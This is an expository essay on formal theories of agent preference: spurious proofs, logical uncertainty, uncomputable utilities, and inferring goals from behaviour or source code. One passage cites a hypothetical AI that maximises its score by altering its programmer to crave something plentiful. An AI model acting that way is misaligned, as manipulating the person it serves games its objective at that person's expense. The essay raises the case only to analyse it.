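Some recent work on updateless agents uses expected utility instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time. Earlier research used agents that had to prove their actions met certain criteria, and it ran into serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem. Agents that reason with probabilities do not face the same obstacles. But using probabilities does not by itself remove spurious arguments, since the module that lost its agent 995 points also reasoned with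 probabilities.

### Letting the logic decide

In *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, Nesov (2012) proposed a more radical fix, which he described as half-baked. He reasoned that if a bad proof system can override the agent's decision, perhaps the proof system should make the decision itself.

The agent in his example watches for a proof of a meaningless statement, B. It takes action 1 if it finds a proof of B, and action 2 if it finds a proof that B is false. Suppose action 1 brings 10, action 2 brings 5, and nothing brings more than 10. Proving B would then secure the best possible utility. Nesov added axioms that make such a statement provable for exactly that reason. For every statement S and every possible utility u, he included the axiom

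[(S is provable ⇒ U = u) and U ≤ u] ⇒ S

When S is B and u is 10, both conditions in the brackets hold, so the system proves B and the agent takes action 1. Nesov wrote that for such an agent the formal system "plays a role of preference", because it determines what the agent should do.

Stuart Armstrong, a commenter on the post, found within a day that the axioms could make the system inconsistent. To see why, let S be "0 = 1" and let u be the actual value of U. Then U = u is true, so "if S is provable, then U = u" is true whether or not S is provable. U ≤ u is also true. Both of the axiom's conditions hold, so it gives 0 = 1. The system can complete this argument once it can prove that U has one of a finite list of values, because the same reasoning works for each value on the list. Nesov agreed that the axioms did not work as stated and amended the post.

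He suggested that one part of the idea might still be worth pursuing without the rest of the proposal. Spurious proofs start from an assumption such as A = 1, which becomes false once the agent proves that it will do something else. Nesov's new arguments start instead from the assumption that A = 1 is *provable*. Proving that A = 2 does not allow the system to conclude that A = 1 has no proof, since it would have to assume its own consistency, so the usual way of constructing a spurious argument no longer works.

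These failures are consistent with the idea that an agent's preference is separate from its behaviour. When Slepnev's misled agent takes 5, the definition of U is unchanged and still assigns 10 to the other action. Nesov described a malicious proof system as making the agent follow a preference "other than its own", which makes sense only if the agent still has its own preference while doing something else.

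The failures are more damaging to the claim that a definition of U is enough to rank the agent's options. The definition determines one number, here 5. To say the agent chose badly, we must also claim that action 2 would have brought 10. But the agent did not take action 2, so in standard logic it is equally true that if A = 2, then U = 3. Any reader of a four-line program can see which statement describes a real consequence, because the program returns 10 for action 2. In `world2`, seeing the connection takes a proof about another program, and in a world as complicated as ours, nobody knows how to separate real consequences from spurious ones.

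The model with the oracle gives one answer, since it allows only one provable utility for each action. The resulting ranking depends on the agent's proof system as well as on its definition of utility, and it omits any action whose utility the system cannot prove. A definition of U therefore ranks the options only when combined with a theory of what each one would lead to. Nesov was still looking for such a theory in 2012.

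## Whether an agent can be ignorant of its own preference

Nesov's agents carry a definition of utility and have to reason about what follows from it. He thought people are in a similar position. A person's preference can be complete and unchanging while the person knows only a little of it, and they may never be able to learn some of it. If he was right, someone who revises their values after long reflection may only have learned something about a preference they had all along.

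### From halting to preference

The argument for this view appeared in a LessWrong thread after Dai had spoken of deliberately changing his own preferences. It relies on an analogy with programs, some of which halt while others run forever. For example, a program might try every combination of positive whole numbers and halt if it finds a, b, c and an exponent n above 2 such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Its text determines whether it halts. But nobody knew whether it would from 1637, when Pierre de Fermat claimed that no such numbers exist, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Running the program wouldn't have settled the question, because however long it ran, it would have shown only that it hadn't halted yet. People learned from Wiles's proof that the program would never halt, but the proof didn't change the program.

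In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If someone had such a method, they could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the method would be wrong about that program.

Nesov's argument then goes as follows:

1. A program's text completely determines whether the program halts.
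2. Someone can have the whole text, run it for as long as they like without changing it, and still never find out.
3. An agent's program determines the agent's preference in a similar way.
4. So an agent can have a completely specified, unchanging preference without knowing everything about it, and may never be able to.

On this view, an argument about what to value works like a proof. It helps someone answer a question they were already asking but does not change the answer. A person engaged in moral reflection is working out what a fixed preference implies, so reflection cannot change the preference.

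The third step is disputed, but even if we grant it, Turing's theorem doesn't show that any particular preference must stay unknown. It rules out a method that works for every program, but someone may still find a proof about a particular one, as Wiles did. To construct a preference that its owner can never work out, we need Gödel's result that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose an agent accepts only what it can prove in a certain consistent system. Its text ranks tea above coffee if a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in that system ever succeeds, and coffee above tea otherwise. Because the system is consistent, the search never succeeds, so coffee is better by the agent's own standard. But the agent can't prove this without proving that the system is consistent, so it will never learn that it prefers coffee.

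The defender of this view in the thread allowed that fully rational agents might exist, but not if their preferences are too powerful, as human preferences may well be. A commenter later pointed out that a designer could choose a preference simple enough to avoid the halting problem. The thermostat program `search` has such a preference, since anyone can work out all its verdicts in a minute. The defender was only guessing that human preferences are too powerful for this, and nobody in the thread gave an argument for it.

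Nesov didn't really need the guess, since a preference can remain unknown just because working it out would take too long, as is true of the last digit of the sum of the first 10^100 primes.

### Yudkowsky's calculator

In the summer of 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on a similar idea about morality. In *The Meaning of Right* he proposed that the word "right" refers to an enormous computation. It includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, as well as the arguments that would sway the person using it. People use this computation every hour, but nobody can write it down, because it is too large and they don't know what it is. He added that a pill that made him want to kill people would not make killing right. The word would still refer to the same computation, but something else would be controlling his actions.

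The philosopher Toby Ord suggested the summary that "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky (2008) rejected it in *Morality as Fixed Computation* with the example of an AI built to do what its programmer wants. The AI gives a future 20 points if it has 20 units of something the programmer wants weakly, and 60 points if it has 30 units of something the programmer wants strongly. If the first thing is hard to obtain, the AI can score more by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it.

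Yudkowsky compared this with two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, the first is built to calculate 2 + 3, and the second is built to calculate what it will itself display. The first can make a mistake, but whatever the second displays is the correct answer to its question. He thought people resemble the first calculator but also don't know what question they are trying to answer, just as the calculator can't inspect its transistors and print out the question it was built to answer.

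A few days later, in *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, he described the "latent development of answers". Someone counts 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle and 103 along the other, then goes home and works out, without looking at the pebbles again, that there are 1,957. Similarly, someone sees a slave being whipped and thinks nothing of it at first, then imagines being in the slave's place and decides, without having to look again, that slavery is wrong.

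The later view is already recognisable in a comment under *Morality as Fixed Computation* that described morality as an algorithm designed to work in many contexts, most of which will never occur. But Yudkowsky was willing to say that arguments change our ultimate values, and even what we count as an argument, as long as all these changes come from a fixed starting point. Nesov reserved "preference" for the part that stays fixed. If Yudkowsky says that a person's values changed and Nesov says that the person's preference didn't, they may be describing the same event.

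### A preference that depends on a digit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates logical uncertainty with a computer that calculates whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd. We can know the computer's whole algorithm and still not know its output.

The same digit could decide a preference. Suppose a program has to paint a door red or blue. Its text gives blue 6 points. It gives red 10 points if the 87,653rd digit is even and nothing if it is odd. The program hasn't calculated the digit, so it has a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 50 per cent in each possibility:

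| | Credence | Points for red | Points for blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is even | 50% | 10 | 6 |
| The digit is odd | 50% | 0 | 6 |
| Expected points | | 5 | 6 |

If the program has to choose now, it paints the door blue. If it calculates first, it will choose red and get 10 points when the digit is even, or choose blue and get 6 when the digit is odd. Calculating first therefore yields 8 points on average, and the program should do it if the effort reduces its score by less than 2 points.

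Calculating the digit may reverse the program's choice without changing its text. If the digit is even, red was the better colour from the start, and a program that painted the door blue without calculating chose sensibly but wrongly by its own standard.

One objection is that this program does know its preference. It wants a red door if the digit is even and a blue one if it is odd, and the only thing it doesn't know is a fact about π. Similarly, someone who wants to take the shorter of two roads knows what they want, even if they don't know which road is shorter.

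We can test the objection by replacing the digit with a coin that somebody has tossed and letting the program see the coin before it paints. The program can know in advance that its best strategy is to paint the door red on heads and blue on tails. The result of the toss determines which input the program receives but doesn't affect how its strategies rank. In the original example, the program sees nothing before it paints, so it has only two strategies, red and blue, and the digit determines which ranks first.

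The answer depends on which of Nesov's two accounts we use. In the spring of 2010 he suggested that a preference is an ordering of strategies, and on that account the agent doesn't know its own preference. That autumn he suggested that a preference is a definition of utility, which the agent has in full without knowing what it implies. On this second account the objection is correct, and Nesov's claim is less surprising, since hardly anyone doubts that an agent can fail to see what its own definitions imply.

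People are worse off than the program because they have no written definition of their preference to consult. Someone who has never thought about what they would sacrifice for a sister can't look up the definition and calculate the answer. Yudkowsky's calculator that can't print out its question has the same problem. The halting argument, by contrast, concerns someone who has the definition but can't work out its consequences.

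Not knowing the definition is ordinary ignorance of a fact about one's own brain, which a good enough scan could in principle reveal without any moral reflection. If people's brains do define their preferences, this ignorance is the better reason to think that people don't know them. This reason doesn't depend on hard mathematics, and the objection about π doesn't affect it.

### Credences about unproved statements

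Standard probability theory does not allow the door program to have a credence of 50 per cent that the digit is even. If the digit is even, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The theory requires an agent to be at least as sure of what follows from a statement as of the statement itself, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. Such an agent can doubt how a coin landed, but not what its own preference implies. Dai's "mathematical intuition" was meant to supply credences for less perfect agents, but he didn't explain how it would produce them.

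Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer called *logical induction*. They treat an agent's credences as market prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 50 per cent. Each day a slow process proves more theorems, and the prices change. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

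For example, suppose the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for later and later digits. A trader could sell one share for each digit, paying out a dollar about one time in ten. The average gain of 20 cents a share would add up without limit. To prevent this, the price must approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this condition. The algorithm learns many patterns long before it could prove them, and it trusts its future credences more than its present ones. An agent still working out its own preference needs the same trust in its future credences, because it should expect to know the preference better after more thought.

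The method also handles statements that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that such statements can have a price above zero, and that the prices of a statement and its negation still add up to a dollar. The agent that could never prove coffee better than tea might therefore think coffee is probably better and order it.

But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and can't choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't determine its credence about the 87,653rd digit on any particular day. Logical induction was still a standard reference in 2026, when *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, presented it as one precise way for an agent with limited computing power to revise its confidence while proofs are still coming in.

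*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows a limit on any such method. No program can compute probabilities for statements of arithmetic if every theorem must have a probability of 1 and the probabilities of statements that exclude each other must add up correctly. At best, a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right value, without ever showing how close the latest one is or whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such estimates useless for finite beings.

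A logical inductor's credences approach probabilities of this kind, so the same limit applies to them. Calling them "useless" seems too harsh, since the inductor also learns patterns as its credences converge. But an agent that uses one to study its own preference cannot, in general, tell how much its opinions still have to change.

### Utility that no program can compute

The door program can calculate how many points each colour is worth, given enough time. Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), argued that a rational agent's preference need not be calculable in this way. He was criticising a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a preference assigns each complete physical description of the universe a number for how good that universe is, and a program could calculate the number from the description to any desired precision.

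Demski's counterexample is a button that an agent may push once, on any day. Pushing it brings 10 points regardless of the day, while never pushing it brings −10. A row of digits can represent the history of the universe, with 0 for a day without a push and 1 for the day of the push. A program can read along the row and return 10 when it finds a 1. But if the row contains only zeros, the program can never return −10, because a 1 might still come later. So no program computes this utility, although the rule is easy to understand.

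An agent with this preference can still estimate how well things are going. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent credence that it will never push the button, 25 per cent that it will push on the first day, 12.5 per cent on the second, and so on, halving each time. It then expects 0 points. After one day without a push its estimate falls to about −3.3, after two days to −6, and after three to about −7.8. It can calculate each estimate without evaluating a whole history. It can see that pushing the button now would earn 10 points, so it pushes.

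Demski therefore starts from the agent's expectations about events instead of a utility function on worlds. Within logical induction, the agent keeps estimating utility and never has to finish calculating it. In this respect it resembles Nesov's agent, which has a definition of U and tries to find out what follows from it, but Demski's agent only has to keep its estimates consistent. Demski points out that if delay has some benefit, such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it will push it eventually.

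Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of rational agents, was unconvinced. In comments under Demski's post, she gave an example in which the expectations are no easier to compute than the utility. Suppose somebody picks a program by tossing coins, and the button gets pushed on day n if the program halts at step n. Anyone can simulate the program for as many days as they like. But the probability that the button ever gets pushed is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, or Ω, which no program can compute. The expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω), or 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute that either. An agent can keep raising its lower bound on Ω by running more programs, but it can't tell how far that bound is from Ω.

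Kosoy also found utilities like this strange and poorly motivated, and noted that an agent with one may have no best policy. For example, if the reward for pushing the button rises slightly every day, pushing it on any given day is worse than pushing it the day after, and never pushing it is worst of all. She preferred to understand computable utilities thoroughly before going further. Demski replied that he wanted to cover every coherent preference, to avoid ruling out any that people actually have.

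Kosoy's example shows that replacing utilities with expectations doesn't always make the problem computable. But it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the preference, and it gives Nesov another case in which an agent can state its goal and never work out how well it should expect to do. Fairly ordinary goals can be like this, such as wanting your family never to die out, if you mean "never" literally. The lack of a best policy isn't a problem for an ordering of strategies, since an ordering can rank every pair without any strategy being best.

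### Discovering a preference or changing it

Kosoy disagreed with Nesov's picture of people more directly. Demski had imagined someone trying to reconcile the values of classical economics, in which only individuals' happiness counts, with a hippie outlook in which people and things have good or bad energy. He thought this philosophical work might never end. Kosoy saw no reason for any natural mathematical theory to settle it. She thought we should describe people as having preferences that change over time, and that an AI would have to study people to learn how those preferences change.

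The commenter in the halting thread had raised a similar difficulty. A designer can store an agent's preference separately from its memory and planning, then ask how the agent would behave with the same knowledge and a different preference. Human minds can't be separated this way. The conclusions a person reaches in a discussion about morality may depend on whether they are hungry or tired, or on a pleasant memory of the night before. The commenter suggested that people who talk about modifying their preferences are really talking about modifying their minds. This point never got an answer because the other side refused to continue until the commenter addressed the claim that preference is not something to be modified.

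Suppose a woman decides before lunch to leave her house to her brother, and after lunch to leave it to a hospital. If she switches back to her brother whenever she is hungry, at least one of these changes of mind can't be a discovery. Someone who calculates a digit of π correctly gets the same result before and after lunch. Yudkowsky made the related point that we can expect a hundred calculators to agree on 19 × 103 before we have seen any of their answers. But as a commenter under *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* observed, anyone who doubts the calculators can check the answer by counting pebbles. People who doubt a moral conclusion have no such check and can only consult more people.

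Stable conclusions aren't enough, because Yudkowsky's murder pill might also have a permanent effect. He and Ord discussed which changes should count as progress. Ord imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that Mary's starting point includes her responsiveness to those arguments as well as her present concern for herself, so her morality may well favour the greatest total pleasure. Ord also asked about someone whose earliest values approve of a second set, which in turn approves of a third set that the earliest values don't approve of. Yudkowsky called this progress, and said the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation.

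He conceded that a person could reach different lasting conclusions by hearing the same arguments in a different order. Even 20 arguments have more than 2 × 10^18 possible orders. He suggested that an AI could consider all the orders together and look for what their outcomes have in common. Suppose someone hears four arguments, which can come in 24 orders. The person ends up thinking that promises matter whatever the order, but gives up meat in only 12 of the 24. It would then be reasonable to say that the person discovered that promises matter. Giving up meat looks more like a change, since nothing in the starting point favoured it over the alternative.

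This suggests that reflection can be partly discovery and partly change, whereas the defender of Nesov's view in the thread treated it only as discovery. Nesov could describe the person's preference as the whole fixed rule that leads from each sequence of experiences to a conclusion. But that rule also covers what the person would conclude after taking the pill. If every conclusion it produces counts as correct, the person can't be wrong, just as Yudkowsky's second calculator is right whatever it displays.

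To avoid that, somebody has to decide which experiences count as reasons. One commenter asked Yudkowsky whether hitting someone with an iron rod is an argument. Yudkowsky had already said that choosing the idealised conditions is a moral judgement, which a person can only make by their current standard. The definition also can't appeal to its own result, because a procedure defined to approve whatever it will eventually approve may never halt, or may give any answer.

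An experimenter can't present the four arguments to the same person in 24 different orders, because the person can't forget them between trials. The experiment would be easy to repeat with a simulated person, but the experimenter would still have to choose which arguments to include.

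## Whether a program settles what it prefers

A complete simulation of a person would show how that person's brain works, but it might not settle what the person prefers. Nesov used the term *preference extraction* for the missing step of deriving a formal preference from an existing agent's program or brain. In 2010 nobody knew how to do this, and it was not obvious that a brain contains one right answer to extract.

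When Dai asked for even an outline of how to analyze a program to find its preference, Nesov said his ideas were too vague to share. He also conceded that no single method would interpret every possible agent as that agent would wish. He said people who wanted to preserve human preference would have to guess at a method that suits humans, though he thought they might find a good way to verify the result.

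His exchange with Dai in January 2010 had already raised a circularity in this plan. Two methods might extract different preferences from the same brain, and the correct method is the one that yields the person's actual preference. So we can't choose the method without already knowing the preference it is meant to find. One suggestion was to work out what kind of object a preference is, which would at least show what properties a correct method must have.

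Circularity like this can sometimes be overcome. The first makers of thermometers had no accurate thermometer to check theirs against, so they compared their instruments with one another and with what they already felt sure of, such as that boiling water is hotter than blood. Similarly, we could reject a method that reports that people generally like being burned. But we would be relying on a belief about people that we held before applying any method, and a great deal depends on such beliefs.

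### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about an agent's goals from behaviour alone. They split the agent into two parts. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* takes a reward function and returns a policy, or strategy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy, so that no further observation could help, and ask which combinations of planner and reward function would produce that policy.

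Take the thermostat program `search`, and let R be minus the distance from 20 degrees at which a command leaves the room. At a reading of 30, the numbers are:

| Command | Resulting temperature | R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| off | 30 | −10 | 10 |
| cool | 20 | 0 | 0 |

At least three explanations fit the thermostat's whole policy:

- It has the reward R and a rational planner, which picks the command with the highest reward.
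- It has the reward −R and an anti-rational planner, which picks the command with the lowest reward. It wants the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and always does the worst thing for that goal.
- It has an indifferent planner, which returns "heat", "off" and "cool" for the three readings whatever the reward function is. Its reward could be R, −R or anything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The indifferent planner proves this because it produces the same policy whatever the reward. Testing the thermostat at every possible reading would therefore not rule out any of the three explanations. The choice between them matters to an engineer who wants to build a more capable machine with the same goal, because a machine built to pursue R would keep the cellar pleasant, while one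 built to pursue −R would make it extremely hot or cold.

Another reward function gives 1 point for doing whatever the policy does and nothing for doing anything else. It also fits every policy when combined with a rational planner. On this reading, no agent ever makes a mistake, not even the thermostat with the mistyped sign.

An AI that did not know which reward function was right could not protect people by choosing cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose outcomes score from 0 to 10 under one goal, and the scores are reversed under the opposite goal. An outcome that scores 7 under the first goal then scores 3 under the opposite goal, so it falls 3 points short of the best under the first and 7 points short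 under the second. The most cautious choice is an outcome that scores 5, which falls 5 points short under both goals, half the worst possible loss.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not solve the problem, even though an anti-rational thermostat looks needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it.

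Suppose the shortest description of any planner and reward function that fit a certain person is a million bits long. Running that planner on that reward function gives the person's policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into an indifferent planner, with a reward of zero for everything. This explanation is only a few lines longer than the shortest one, so it is among the simplest available. So is the explanation that the person wants only to do exactly what they do. And whatever the reasonable planner and reward function are, two minus signs turn them into an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward, adding almost nothing to the length.

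These results assume a programming language in which such conversions are short. Somebody could design a language that gives the right explanation the shortest description, but only if they already knew which explanation was right. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer than the empty ones. It would have to specify how strongly every bias affects every decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods, and a full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, and the same person may judge differently at different times. So a reasonable explanation would contain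 information about whoever is judging, which the policy does not contain.

A critic on LessWrong answered that the same reasoning would count against physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws. In an empty alternative, the universe began as a void and its laws are a list of everything that happened next. Many people still trust Occam's razor to find the real laws. The critic also pointed out that a reasonable explanation of a person may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The empty explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to include that behaviour in some form.

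This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it does little to separate a goal from its opposite. A physical law written with two needless minus signs still gives the right predictions, but a machine given −R without its matching planner would pursue the reverse of what the person wanted. Getting the right goal would therefore depend on a few bits of description length. Replying for the paper, one coauthor conceded that two extra bits of information would exclude the standard empty explanations, but others nearly as empty would take their place until somebody had in effect written in the right one by hand. The reply added that dividing an agent into a planner and a reward is a choice about how to describe it, not a natural fact about the world.

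### Looking inside the program

The theorem concerns policies, and Nesov had already suspected that a policy is not enough to settle what an agent prefers. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider what examining the program could add. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money, or she may want to win Bob's affection by letting him take it, and in this hand those goals are exact opposites.

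Alice might be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. Or she might be running one that estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could see which program she was running would know whether she was pursuing the money or Bob.

Those two programs would act differently in other hands, so a patient observer could also tell them apart. But the text can help even when two programs always act alike. Take a thermostat that receives only 10 or 30 degrees and can only heat or cool:

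```
steady(reading):
    change = {heat: +10, cool: -10}
    return the command c that makes
        |reading + change[c] - 20| smallest

contrary(reading):
    change = {heat: -10, cool: +10}
    return the command c that makes
        |reading + change[c] - 20| largest
```

At 10 degrees, `contrary` calculates that heating would take the room to 0 and cooling would take it to 20. It picks the temperature further from 20, so it heats. At 30 degrees, it calculates that cooling would take the room to 40, so it cools. `steady` gives the same commands in both cases. The obvious reading is that `contrary` prefers extreme temperatures but has the effects of heating and cooling reversed. If an engineer corrected its predictions, it would heat hot rooms.

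This reading depends on what the symbols stand for. The figures in `contrary` may record the fault that each command is meant to correct, rather than predictions. Heating would be for a room 10 degrees too cold, and cooling for one 10 degrees too warm. The program would then be looking for the command that best matches the room's actual fault, and its goal would be the ordinary one. The word "change" supports the first interpretation, but programmers sometimes choose misleading names, and a brain contains no names. Armstrong and Mindermann attach the same condition to their poker example. We can read Alice's program only if its variables mean what they seem to mean, and in a human being we would first have to find the variables.

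They call the missing ingredient a *normative assumption*, a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No observation of the agent can supply it. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share many such assumptions.

We can't get the assumption by asking the person, because we need it to interpret her answer. Suppose we ask Ana how to interpret her, and she says we should treat her as roughly rational. If we already treat her that way, we conclude that this is what she wants. If we treat her as anti-rational, we take her answer as an attempt to get what she wants that is bound to fail, so we conclude that she wants us to treat her as anti-rational. In both cases, we conclude that she wants the interpretation we started with.

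Armstrong later proposed a definition that includes a normative assumption from the start. People build mental models of real and imagined situations, and within those models they mark some outcomes as better than others. For example, someone might imagine a person drowning and mark helping as good. Armstrong called such a model, together with its mark, a *proto-preference*. He assumed that a person's preferences are whatever results from combining these marks and resolving conflicts between them. Since the marks are part of how a brain works, two people with the same policy could have different preferences, and the theorem no longer applies.

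People have only a few such models in mind at any moment, so part of the proposal was to ask what they would think if a question brought up something new, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The question has to be short so that it draws out a judgement without changing the person much. Different wordings would still produce contradictory judgements, and someone would have to decide how to combine them.

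A commenter doubted that anyone could yet say which models and marks belong to a person. When Ana imagines how Ben will feel about losing at chess, her brain contains a model of Ben in which losing is bad. A scanner must not record this as Ana's own preference, since she may hope he loses. The commenter also worried that a machine copying a person's models would copy their mistakes about engineering. Armstrong answered that the central cases are clear enough. A machine that knows someone wants to help a drowning stranger can save the stranger in ways that person never thought of. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say they could not identify such models within ten years, but still found this the most promising approach to learning human values.

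Better predictions would not remove the need for an assumption. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts Armstrong's project with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we ascribe beliefs and goals to something to predict what it will do. Armstrong ascribes preferences to people in order to satisfy them. The indifferent planner predicts a person perfectly but does not help us satisfy that person's preferences.

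### Fitting a goal to hypothetical decisions

Nesov suggested collecting many simple hypothetical events involving people, including their reflections on abstract problems, and looking for the formal goal that best explains those events as decisions made for the sake of their consequences. He did not want to include all behaviour, because much of what people do does not come from weighing consequences.

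A critic objected that a method designed always to give an answer will also answer confused questions. Asked whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, the method would return yes or no when it should reject the question. The critic saw no reason to think that questions about human preference are any less confused. Nesov replied that he would explain actions, such as pressing certain buttons on a keyboard, by asking what goal they serve. He did not see how anyone could apply this to a few remarks about trees.

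That reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because a best-fitting goal can exist even for a system that has no goal. The standard method for fitting a straight line to data will fit one even to points arranged in a circle. A statistician would notice how badly the line fits, and we can check goals in a similar way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness (2024)* models how a system would behave if it were pursuing a given utility function, then measures how well the model predicts what the system does. If even the best-fitting goal predicted people's decisions poorly, we would have some reason to think the question was confused.

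A good fit is harder to interpret, since the goal "do exactly what you do" fits every agent. Nesov's method would exclude it only by favouring shorter or more natural goals, and somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for that. *Formalising the intentional stance 1 (2024)* makes this dependence explicit by defining a system as an "as-if agent" only with respect to a chosen theory of rationality. Oesterheld (2016) takes a Bayesian approach to the utility functions of physical objects, assigning each possible utility function a probability before looking at the object. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the evidence has no definite weight until somebody also assigns probabilities to planners.

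### A decision algorithm for a brain

June Ku wrote an entire extraction method as computer code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the project, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. These assumptions are meant to leave only the philosophical problem of how to derive a brain's values from the physical facts about it.

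Ku's method begins by finding the decision algorithm that a brain runs. Each candidate algorithm comes with a rule for translating brain states into the algorithm's states, such as beliefs and desires. A candidate passes only if letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its state gives the same result as translating its state and then running the algorithm. Among the candidates that pass, Ku prefers one that describes the brain's behaviour compactly. Ku also asks for *charity*, which means favouring an interpretation in which the brain's beliefs are coherent and its actions serve its goals.

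Charity rules out the anti-rational reading of Ana, but it can also explain away real mistakes. The mistyped thermostat looks more rational if we interpret it as preferring to leave a 30-degree room as it is, whereas a compact description may favour a single target of 20 degrees and one wrong number. The choice between these readings depends on how much weight charity and compactness each receive, and nothing in the thermostat determines that.

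The method then works out what the person would value after making better decisions about what to value. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains that the method simulates every way the person might develop and combines the resulting values. It gives more weight to developments that satisfy the person's own standards for changing their mind, and less to those that turn them into somebody else. One reader asked how Ku could separate values from distortions, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own standards.

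This is a useful answer to the case of the woman who leaves her house to a different heir whenever she is hungry. Unless she thinks hunger should guide her choice of heir, her change of mind is a distortion. But the method relies on the same charitable interpretation to identify her standards in the first place.

Another commenter pointed out that a device's internal workings may not determine its goal. A strip of metal that bends in the heat and closes a switch might control a heater or an air conditioner, and we cannot say what temperature the device is meant to maintain until we know which. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, while a brain can refer to things in the outside world because it reasons about what causes its sensations. That may be true of people, but it implies that a simple thermostat has no goal about the room.

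Nobody can run Ku's method on a brain. Ku thought everything in it was computable except the length of the shortest description, which a program could approximate. But Ku also said the running time might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". The method is still more specific than anything from 2010, because a critic can point to the line of code that contains the disputed assumption.

### A utility function from source code

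Kosoy, who had doubted that reflection reveals a fixed preference, also designed a way to derive a utility function from an agent. In her plan, PreDCA, an AI identifies the agents who could have prevented it from existing, works out which of them are its users, and pursues their utility functions. The plan requires a measure of how well an agent serves any given goal.

The idea is to compare the agent with strategies chosen at random. An agent is good at pursuing a goal if few random strategies would do as well. The thermostat has 27 possible strategies, so we can count them in a simplified version that ignores the agent's beliefs. Let the goal "20 degrees" give one point for each of the three readings from which the room reaches 20:

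| Program | Goal | Strategies that do at least as well | Evidence for the goal, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | 20 degrees | 1 | 4.75 |
| `search` | anything but 20 degrees | 27 | 0 |
| `search` with the wrong sign | 20 degrees | 7 | 1.95 |
| `search` with the wrong sign | do exactly what it does | 1 | 4.75 |
| `idle` | 20 degrees | 19 | 0.51 |
| `idle` | always be off | 1 | 4.75 |

The last column shows how many times we would have to halve 27 to reach the number of strategies in the column before it. Every agent perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does, so Kosoy also penalises a goal for the length of its description. Saying that the mistyped thermostat aims at 20 degrees loses 2.8 bits of evidence. If "heat at 10, otherwise off" takes at least 3 bits more to describe than "20 degrees", the method implies that the thermostat wants 20 degrees and makes a mistake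 at 30. For `idle`, it implies that the program wants to be off. Most people would judge both cases the same way.

The method infers an agent's preferences by assuming that agents are better than chance at getting what they want and that they want fairly simple things. With only three readings, the verdict on what the mistyped thermostat prefers could easily change with the language we use to describe goals. The verdict should be more stable for a person, who makes so many decisions that listing them all would take far longer than describing almost any goal.

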